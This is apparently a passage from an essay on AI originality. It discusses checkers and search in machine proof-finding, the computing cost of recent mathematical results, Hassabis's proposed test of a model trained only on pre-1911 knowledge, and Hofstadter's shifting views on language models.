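In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe the difference between these results as a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify the answer, such as proofs and most programs, and open-ended tasks. Their explanation fits the evidence well, since an automatic checker helps a model both in training and in use, and nobody has one that can tell whether a research question or a metaphor is good.

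A skeptic can argue that the machines aren't imagining anything. They generate candidates very quickly, and a checker rejects the bad ones, which a person would do using judgment.

Lean can check whether a move in a proof is valid, but not whether it leads anywhere. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten valid moves at each. That makes 10⁵⁰ sequences, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years. If the program can narrow the ten moves to 1.2 on average, only about 9,100 sequences remain. Nearly all the saving comes from the program's ability to pick promising moves, which the checker doesn't supply once the model is trained.

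The October release suggests that the models have originality to a useful degree. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about eleven times that estimate. This is still far from a blind search. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21 percent were counterexamples, which a search might find by chance.

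People work in a similar way. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who posed the original version of the conjecture about spheres, thought that invention consisted largely of choosing the few useful combinations among countless useless ones. By that description, a model that proposes a new code because it looks promising is doing what an inventive mathematician does, and a checker only makes its wrong guesses matter less. If P equaled NP, finding a proof would never be much harder than checking one, and this kind of imagination would be unnecessary. Aaronson puts the chance that P and NP differ at 96 percent.

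Search with a checker can replace the slow, careful part of human judgment that catches errors, but it still needs good candidates to check. The skeptic has a stronger case about questions. People posed all four of the famous problems, and they invented the permanent, the lasagna module and the idea of a smooth sphere. A conjecture worth 167 years of effort is itself an original idea, and a checker can't determine which conjectures are worth making.

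### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who led the 2007 study of imagination in people with amnesia, has proposed a test that comes closer to this. The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026) that he wants to know whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. In 1915, Albert Einstein completed that theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time.

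The year 1911 is a good choice because a large library by then held almost everything Einstein would use for general relativity, but nobody had put it together. He had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces of any number of dimensions, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that combined these couldn't have found the answer in its training data, and physicists already agree that the idea was new and important.

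The test isn't entirely open-ended, because a theory can be checked against Mercury's orbit, and a wrong one will usually give the wrong number. The prompt can also give away most of the answer, as "find a theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit by treating space as curved" would. A strict version of the test would ask only what is wrong with physics.

Researchers at the University of Zurich have built something like the model this experiment would need, though for historians rather than physicists. Their History LLMs project, announced in 2025, includes a model with 4 billion parameters whose training texts stop at 1913. The main difficulty is the amount of training text. The Zurich models learned from about 80 billion tokens, while the modern system in Morris and colleagues' example learned from 15 trillion, nearly 190 times as much. There may not be enough surviving text from before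 1911 to train a model of the kind that proves theorems today. The builders would also have to remove every later footnote, preface and misdated reprint, since one mention of curved spacetime could spoil the experiment.

Success on this test would therefore be stronger evidence than failure. It would count heavily against the view that machines can only recombine what they know, unless Einstein did only that too. Failure would mean little, because it could come from a lack of text rather than a lack of imagination, and because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed the same test.

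### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, has spent his career studying analogy and creativity, including what a machine would need to have ideas. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, in which case it might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having general intelligence. Hofstadter did expect machines to surpass people eventually, and *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* quotes his estimate that this was a "couple of centuries" away.

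In a 2023 interview he said that recent language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and might soon leave humanity behind. He was disturbed partly by their design, which passes signals in only one direction to produce each word. He had thought that real thinking needed loops, in which a mind keeps returning to its own activity, and so he had underestimated what such a program could do.

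His change of mind is better evidence about timing than about originality, because it came three years before the results in mathematics and was a response to fluent conversation rather than new ideas. That same summer, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had produced in his name, about why he had written his book, sounded nothing like him.
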